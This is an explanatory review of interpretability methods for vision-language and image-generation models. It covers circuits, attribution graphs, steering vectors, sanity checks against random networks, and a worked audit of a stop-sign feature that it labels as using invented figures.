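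This seems to contradict the 2023 experiments, which found that cross-attention layers mostly did not matter. The results probably differ because the experiments copied in opposite directions. Restoring one cross-attention layer isn't enough to bring back Van Gogh's style while all the others still receive the damaged prompt, but removing Van Gogh from several neighbouring layers can be enough to lose it. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarises the literature as finding that cross-attention brings in the prompt's meaning while self-attention deals more with layout. The 2023 result for style shows that this division is only approximate.

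In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the words for a concept contributed to the image positions through attention in each block. They then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, changing four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested, but removing Van Gogh's style required changing about 12. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities depended on fewer blocks than animals did. This may be because the model learned about animals from far more varied pictures, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

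### The same task in pictures and in words

Finding one important layer reveals little about the steps of a computation. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for whole circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, using five tasks that each had an image version and a text version. In the counting task, for instance, the model gets either a picture of several objects or a list of their names, and has to say how many bananas there are. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. The models were usually more accurate on the text versions.

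Patching every attention head and neuron separately would take too long, so the team estimated the effects from gradients:

effect ≈ | (a_changed − a_clean) × average of ∂d/∂a |

Here a is the activation of one head or neuron at one position, and the average covers five points between the two inputs. This gives scores for all parts at once. The team kept the highest-scoring parts and overwrote everything else with activations from the changed run. They called the result faithful to the extent that it preserved d:

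faithfulness = (d_circuit − d_changed) / (d_clean − d_changed)

With the earlier values of 4 and −3, a circuit that gives d = 3 has a faithfulness of 6/7, or 86%. For each task, the team used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the parts for text and 15% for images, which take up more positions.

The circuits for the two versions of a task overlapped by 18% on average, on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% means identical circuits. The overlap was close to zero at the positions of the picture or list, 12% at the question and 38% at the position that produces the answer.

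Different parts can still do the same job, so the researchers swapped sections between the picture and text circuits. Swapping the question or answer sections in either direction reduced faithfulness only slightly. When they swapped the sections that process the picture or the list, faithfulness fell to the level of random parts. The models apparently handle the question and answer similarly in both versions, but process the data differently.

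The hidden states for a picture became more similar to those for the matching text, but mostly in late layers, after the model had already passed the information on to later positions. So the team recorded the image states from a late layer, ran the model again and inserted them at an earlier layer. This "back-patching" raised accuracy on the picture tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between the picture and text tasks.

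The researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, which probably inflates the gain somewhat. Extra processing could also help, whatever the content. But the same procedure applied to text gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases, so neither effect seems enough to explain the gain. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for facts in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 for moods in Pixtral.

Visual tokens resembled text from the start when read with LatentLens, which compares them with text states from any layer. Nikankin and colleagues, however, compared states at the same layer. Both results could be right if visual tokens enter the model in a form that text takes on only in later layers.

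### Graphs of features

The 2025 survey by Lin, Basu and colleagues still listed circuits for multimodal tasks as an open problem. Researchers have since built attribution graphs for a vision-language model and for image generators. These graphs trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers.

The method replaces each feed-forward network with a transcoder, which approximates its output using a few active features. The method then holds the attention weights and normalization at the values they had for the input being studied. With these fixed, each earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times a weight, and the contributions add up exactly. For example, an "Earth" feature might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from "blue sphere", 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from "clouds" and 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4 from "red surface". If the total is 2.5, the remaining 0.3 comes from what the transcoders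 did not reproduce, and the graph keeps it as a separate error node.

In February 2026, Yang, Xiong and colleagues published the first such graphs for a vision-language model, Gemma 3 4B, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. They gave the model pictures of Mars and Earth with the text "This is the planet". When they suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars and activated those from the Earth graph, the later features and the answer changed to Earth.

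The graphs also suggested how the model makes some mistakes. When the model was shown a hand with six fingers, it had features that could support counting, but strong features for hands in general activated the path to "five". When it was shown a picture of the sum 1 + 2, its middle layers contained visual features for the digit 3, as if it had done part of the sum in visual form. Yang and colleagues caution that they often can't tell whether such a feature takes part in the calculation or only represents its result.

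The team found features that combined visual and verbal meaning only from about layer 20 of 34 onward. They studied one model, people grouped the features into circuits by hand, and the team judged the interventions mostly by looking at the output. They also ran the interventions with transcoders in place, so the model they tested differed slightly from the original Gemma.

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) studied the same Gemma model and traced words in captions to small regions of the picture. As a control, they paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant pictures. The graphs then had very few connections from the image to the answer, as they should. Removing the highest-scoring image patches also had almost no effect, but this is weaker evidence, because removing any patch would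 have no effect if the model wasn't using the picture.

They also tried to detect hallucinated answers from the shape of the graph, such as the distance between connected tokens, but the detector was too weak to rely on. With 100 hallucinated answers and 50 correct ones, its AUC was 0.68, meaning it would score a random hallucinated answer higher than a random correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

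#### A cat, a dog and a white stop sign

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the method to a version of FLUX.1 that makes a picture in four steps. Its 80 graphs show how the source of information shifts as the picture forms. Text positions supplied 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Some of this shift is inevitable, since the image positions contain only noise at first, but an intervention supported the conclusion. Suppressing the text features for a cat removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two.

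One graph contained a text feature that was active on the word "dog" and had negative connections to image features for cats. The researchers guessed that it kept cats out of pictures of dogs. Inverting this feature alone turned none of 36 dogs into cats. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 pictures but produced only one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of pictures, but this test also used weaker changes than the separate ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of inverting the text feature.

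Mazur and colleagues also tested whether graphs are better than simpler ways of choosing features. Image generators often give things their usual colour even when the prompt asks for a different one, so a request for a white stop sign may produce a red one. The researchers suppressed an image feature for red together with three text features, which they selected in four ways. A person judged 240 pictures for each method without knowing which method had produced them.

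| What they suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| The red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red and the three that stand out from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red and the three that are usually active with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
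| Red and three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph scored 82.1%, against 76.7% for features that are usually active with red, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Its main advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects. Even so, it ruined all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry, perhaps because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

### Whether writing and drawing share concepts

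Nikankin and colleagues compared two kinds of input. A related question about output is whether the direction that makes a unified model write about happy people also makes it draw them.

In October 2026, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, using UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which generate text and image tokens with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they took 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They averaged the difference in hidden states between the two sentences across all pairs to get a steering vector. They made a second vector from 100 pairs of edited pictures. They then added each vector to the hidden states while the model generated text or images.

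A language model compared the steered output with the normal one and judged which showed more of the concept. The table below gives the success of a vector from the other modality divided by the success of a vector from the same modality, averaged over models and layers. A value of 1 means both worked equally well.

| Concept | Text vector, steering pictures | Picture vector, steering text |
| --- | --- | --- |
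| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Text vectors steered pictures well for everything except left and right. The values above 1 are partly due to poor picture vectors, which steered pictures only about half as well in Emu3.5 and Liquid as in UniAR. Picture vectors were less effective at steering text, especially for size.

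Some vectors had unexpected effects. A vector for formal language, made only from text, put people in more formal clothes. A vector for the difference between English and French produced mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters. These results suggest that a vector can transfer a concept's associations as well as the concept, so "shared" may mean something looser than one concept used in two places.

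The vectors can be similar even though text and images occupy separate regions. Suppose the hidden states for happy and sad sentences are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and those for happy and sad pictures are (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). A happy picture is then much closer to a sad picture than to a happy sentence, but the difference between happy and sad is (0, 2) for both sentences and pictures. The pattern is rougher in UniAR's middle layers, where the two emotion vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.47.

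Zeng and colleagues also cite less encouraging work. One group found that facts edited in the text part of a unified model mostly did not appear in its pictures. Another found that steering vectors transferred well from text to pictures but poorly from pictures to text. The second group mainly studied BAGEL, whose separate weights for images may explain part of the disagreement.

### From an answer to a picture of it

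Sharing a direction for happiness is much easier than working out an answer and then drawing it. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked models to draw 3 − 2 erasers, or to draw the animal that "A" stands for, given that A means 1 and 1 means a cat. Each letter puzzle had two versions with different answers, and a model had to solve both, so it would fail if it always drew a cat.

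BAGEL's average score was 0.03 out of 1, and the other open models scored about as low. When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, its score rose to 0.51. It could therefore solve many of the problems in text and draw the results, but it rarely did both without writing the steps down. The V-Lens results are consistent with this, since V-Lens seldom drew an object that BAGEL had only inferred.

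Training can close part of the gap. The researchers fine-tuned BAGEL on correct pictures that it had made after writing out its reasoning, but left the reasoning out of the training data. When BAGEL answered without writing out its reasoning, its score on one-step sums rose from 0.07 to 0.29. They also taught models facts about invented characters through text. Most models failed to use these facts in pictures, but writing out the reasoning helped here too.

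A second test is harder to interpret, though its results seem even more damning. In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models the same 2,164 questions twice, once for a written answer and once for a picture of the answer in white letters on black. UniLIP scored 84% for correctness in text and 0.3% in pictures.

As a control, the team gave the models the answers and asked them only to draw the words. UniLIP scored 4%, and no unified model exceeded about 11%. Jiang and colleagues argue that poor lettering isn't the cause, because scores on the two drawing tasks were barely correlated. But a low correlation is weak evidence when nearly all the scores are close to zero. Qwen-Image is a better comparison, as it scored 48% when drawing given words and 7% when answering in pictures. The team didn't ask it for written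 answers, so we don't know how many of the questions it could have answered at all.

### Strong pushes, spare parts and narrow tasks

Interventions show that changing an internal state has an effect, but the changed state may never occur in normal use. In the stop sign experiment, Mazur and colleagues multiplied feature activations by −80. No ordinary prompt would put the model in that state, because a transcoder's features pass through a ReLU and can't normally be negative. Zeng and colleagues increased the strength of their vectors until the output broke down. At the strength where steering text worked best, fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of its usual level. Patching with matched image pairs reduces this problem, but a patched run still combines a puppy state at one position with goat states everywhere else.

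When a researcher disables one head, another may also take over and hide the effect. Nikankin and colleagues describe their interchangeable question and answer sections as "a form of redundancy". Their result shows that different parts can do the same job, but it doesn't show that one compensates when another fails. Disabling heads in pairs would reveal some backups, but a model with 1,000 heads has almost 500,000 pairs.

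Feature graphs take a lot of compute even for small models. Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders on eight high-end GPUs for about 60 hours. Computing one graph then took 20 minutes, and finding out what activates its roughly 1,000 features took 20 GPU-hours. In an image generator, each graph covers a single denoising step, and one for FLUX.1 took about 40 minutes.

Despite this effort, each result covers very little. Nikankin and colleagues needed 30 circuits to cover five tasks in two formats across three models, and all of them apply to prompts with a fixed layout and a one-word answer. Other circuits might also pass their test. Each of Mazur and colleagues' graphs explains one feature at one layer, position and step. For features at image positions, the named sources account for only 46% of the value being explained, and errors account for 30%. The graphs show what information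 attention carried from a position, but not why the model attended to it.

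## Checking an explanation and measuring what it leaves out

Whether an explanation looks sensible is a poor guide to its quality, though people tend to rely on it. Heat maps, probes, feature dictionaries and circuits can all look sensible for a network that has learned nothing. The checks below start with that problem and end by measuring how much a good explanation still misses.

### Trying the method on a random network

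In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI models have similar problems, and that researchers should check an explanation by repeating the analysis that produced it on a network with random weights.

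*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heat maps by replacing an image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block from the output back to the input, and comparing each new map with the original. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map after several blocks had been randomized.

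A saliency map that barely changes when a model's layers are randomized is a reason for suspicion, but this test can't rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise passes easily, since two samples of noise never look alike. Guided backpropagation also did better than plain gradients when they covered parts of a picture and measured the effect on the model's output. Randomizing only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, so if the earlier layers ignore the surface of a lake, a good map should ignore it both before and after randomization. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on some tasks.

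Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized copies of them. In the larger models, automatic scores for how well a description fitted a feature were similar for both. The scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. Much of the readability probably comes from the text itself, in which most words are rare and each always enters the network as the same vector. But features in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

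In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

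They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping parts of them random or close to random:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are a little less damning than they look, because in the version that came closest to full training, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature. When the directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. In one comparison, detecting a concept with one feature still worked as well as with full training, so doing well on that test is very little evidence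 that a dictionary has learned the model's features.

*The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the real network and to B random ones, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which scores as well as the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applied the test to probes on BERT, an early language model, using 100 random versions. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. Results for parts of speech were distinguishable only at the middle layers.

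The choice of random network determines what the test can show. In Pythia-160m, a small model, probes could predict the location of a named place from the word vectors alone, with an R² of about 0.45. With those vectors kept and the later layers randomized, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors, so they added some information about location, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Rotating the hidden states is another possible baseline, but only for claims about individual neurons.

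### Repeating the analysis

The next check is to repeat the analysis with new inputs and a new random seed. Sparse autoencoders often fail this check, as described earlier. A claim about one model needs this check, and a claim about how vision-language models work in general also needs to be tested on other models.

A result can repeat across examples without being specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found circuits for individual examples and compared them. When the circuits consisted of whole model components, many of the same components recurred across examples of a task, and removing them hurt accuracy much more than removing random ones. But removing one task's circuit hurt accuracy on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were much more task-specific, but only a small part of each example's circuit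 recurred. Checking a repeated result therefore requires testing on an unrelated task as well as comparing with random parts.

### Predicting unseen inputs

An explanation should also predict what the model does on inputs that weren't used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found separate circuits for variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variants. Only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits worked on each other's variants.

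New inputs are most useful when the proposed explanation and a plausible alternative predict different results. If a feature might respond to dogs or to grass, ten photographs of dogs indoors will help more than another thousand of dogs on grass.

### Whether interventions agree

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still misdescribe what a part of the model does. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for ten new ones.

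Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The neurons have nearly the same activations whatever the question, so setting them to zero removes a constant signal that the model needs. Yavuz found no sign that they held information about Paris or any other particular city. Testing a claim about what neurons represent therefore requires replacing their activations with values that carry different content but are otherwise normal.

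*Position* (2026) lists other assumptions behind activation patching that researchers often leave unstated. The chosen parts must include every route that matters, the patch must not open a route that the model doesn't normally use, and the score must measure the property that the claim is about.

### Rival explanations that fit equally well

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria can single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this, such as:

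- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas give the same answers but use different intermediate results. If a and b are both 1, "a OR b" is 1, while both intermediate results of the other formula are 0.

The network was small enough for the researchers to check every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

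They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and they matched the network in 159 ways in total. At most one of these accounts could be the unique explanation, but the tests did not distinguish it from the others.

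*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that matching a network to an algorithm becomes meaningless if researchers may use any mapping between the two, however complicated. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one circuit can have several interpretations at different levels of detail, which need not contradict each other.

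#### Do richer tasks remove the rivals?

A network trained on more tasks might have fewer competing explanations, because it would have less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, with no significant change after that. However, increasing the size of each hidden layer from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Large models have both richer tasks and far more neurons, so we can't tell from these toy networks which effect would be stronger in a large model.

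Results from language models suggest that finding one explanation that works doesn't rule out others. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name. The researchers searched for a set of connections that could do the task alone, then for another that overlapped with it as little as possible. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but the model got every answer right with either set alone.

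This is strong evidence that more than one circuit can meet the usual criteria, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. Removing the smaller set of connections leaves about 93% of the larger set in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing. Either the connections they share matter a great deal, or the larger set works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

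Yavuz found rival explanations without removing the rest of the model. In three small language models, copying 12 activations from a simpler question could make the model give an intermediate step as its answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar" for a question about *The Lion King*. Copying all 12 had this effect for 28 questions. For 17 of those, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough on its own. The 17 included 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less sure of its answer and 4 of the 13 where it was more sure, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

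#### Do rivals matter in practice?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation only needs to be useful for prediction or control. In an example from *The Dead Salmons* that helps test this, two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B.

Either circuit is enough for monitoring the model, because A always predicts the output. But switching off A to stop the behaviour changes nothing. So the reply works for some purposes, such as monitoring, but not for most attempts to remove a dangerous ability.

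In this example, interventions can show which circuit is correct. If we force A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0, so that circuit is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate circuits.

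*The Dead Salmons* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would also report the remaining error and uncertainty. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them instead of picking one. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

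### How much is left over

Researchers measure coverage in three main ways. For hidden states x with average x̄ and reconstructions x̂,

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A measure of behaviour instead puts the reconstructions into the model and compares the loss with the loss when the hidden states are set to zero:

behaviour retained = 1 − (L_reconstructed − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

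The simplest measure is the share of features or neurons that have a name. Another is how much of the model's behaviour is retained when reconstructions replace its hidden states. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with reconstructions is 2.4 and the loss with zeros is 10.0. The reconstructions retain 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%, of the behaviour. If we use the average hidden state as the baseline instead of zeros and get a loss of 4.0, the same reconstructions retain only 1 − 0.4/2, or 80%.

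| Measure | Compared with | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | Variation in the hidden states | A few large dimensions can dominate |
| Behaviour retained | Damage from a chosen replacement | A harsher replacement raises the score |
| Units named | All units examined | Trivial and vital units count equally |

These percentages have different denominators, so we can't add them or use them to rank explanations. We can't multiply them either, because if a dictionary explains 70% of the variance and half its features have names, the named features could account for nearly all of that 70% or almost none of it. We also can't add percentages across layers, because the residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next.

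An autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still score low on other measures. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset. In every combination the autoencoder explained at least 89% of the variance, but none scored above 0.44 out of 1 on how well descriptions predicted feature activations. The two scores meant to measure interpretability directly didn't correlate with each other.

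### Errors of automated judges

Many of these scores depend on a language model's judgment, which adds its own errors. In the method of Chiaburu and colleagues, one model captions 16 parts of each picture. Another model reads the captions, guesses what a feature responds to and predicts its activation on other pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A low score can therefore mean that the feature is unclear, the captions missed something or the guess was bad.

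The researchers compared this judge with 16 people on two features. Across 14 pictures, their scores correlated at 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the agreement could be weak or very strong. The judge also predicted activations better than the average person did, so a high score doesn't guarantee that people will find a description equally useful. LatentLens used GPT-5 as its judge and ran a larger check against people, but those people were the researchers themselves.

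Judges also do well when the alternatives are too easy to rule out, such as the random text that Korznikov and colleagues used. Similarly, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) notes that people choosing between fixed options can often work out the answer by elimination, more easily for some models than for others.

People can correct for some of these errors by checking a sample. Suppose the sample shows that a judge accepts 90% of good descriptions and 20% of bad ones. If the judge accepts 48% of all descriptions, the share of good ones is (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 40%. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the features being scored as on the sample.

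### An audit of a stop sign feature

Suppose a dictionary for a vision-language model contains a feature labeled "detects stop signs in photos and text". The ten inputs that activate it most strongly all fit the label, and an automated judge using the label can distinguish inputs that activate the feature from random photographs and sentences with 94% accuracy. This figure and all the counts below are invented.

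1. **Random networks.** The auditor trains dictionaries on 20 copies of the model with random weights and picks the best stop sign feature from each, separately for photographs and text. No copy does as well as the real feature on photographs (p = 1/21 = 0.048), but six do on text (p = 7/21 = 0.33). Verdict: the claim about photographs survives, just. The claim about text is in doubt, because a random network can also respond to the word "stop".

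2. **Repetition.** The feature is active on 181 of 200 photographs of stop signs from the original collection and 176 of 200 from a new one. Four of five retrained dictionaries have a feature that responds to nearly the same photographs. Verdict: the result for photographs repeats well enough.

3. **Unseen inputs.** The feature is active on 62 of 100 photographs of other red road signs, but on only 8 of 50 stop signs repainted blue. In text, it is active on 130 of 200 sentences that contain "stop" but don't mention a sign, and on 6 of 100 descriptions of a stop sign that avoid the word. The judge missed this because few random photographs show red signs. Verdict: the label is wrong. "Red road signs in photos and the word 'stop' in text" fits better.

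4. **Intervention.** The auditor suppresses the feature on 100 photographs for which the model correctly answers "stop sign". The answer changes for 38, compared with 2 for an equally active random feature. Zero is a normal value for this feature, so the change doesn't put the model in a strange state. On 100 text questions about stop signs, suppressing the feature changes 3 answers and suppressing the random one changes 2. Verdict: the model uses the feature for photographs, but there is no evidence that it does for text.

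5. **Rivals.** Three other features, which respond to eight-sided shapes, large lettering and road junctions, together change 35 of the 100 answers about photographs. Suppressing all four features changes 81, more than 38 and 35 combined, so for at least 8 photographs one group can make up for the loss of the other. Verdict: this is one of several features behind the answer.

6. **What is left over.** With all four features suppressed, the model still answers "stop sign" for 19 photographs. The dictionary explains 80% of the variance at this layer, but that figure doesn't reveal whether those 19 answers depend on the missing 20%, on other features or on another layer. Verdict: the explanation is incomplete even for these 100 photographs.

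The auditor can still make the narrower claim that, in photographs, the feature responds mainly to red road signs and the model often uses it, along with other features, to recognize a stop sign.
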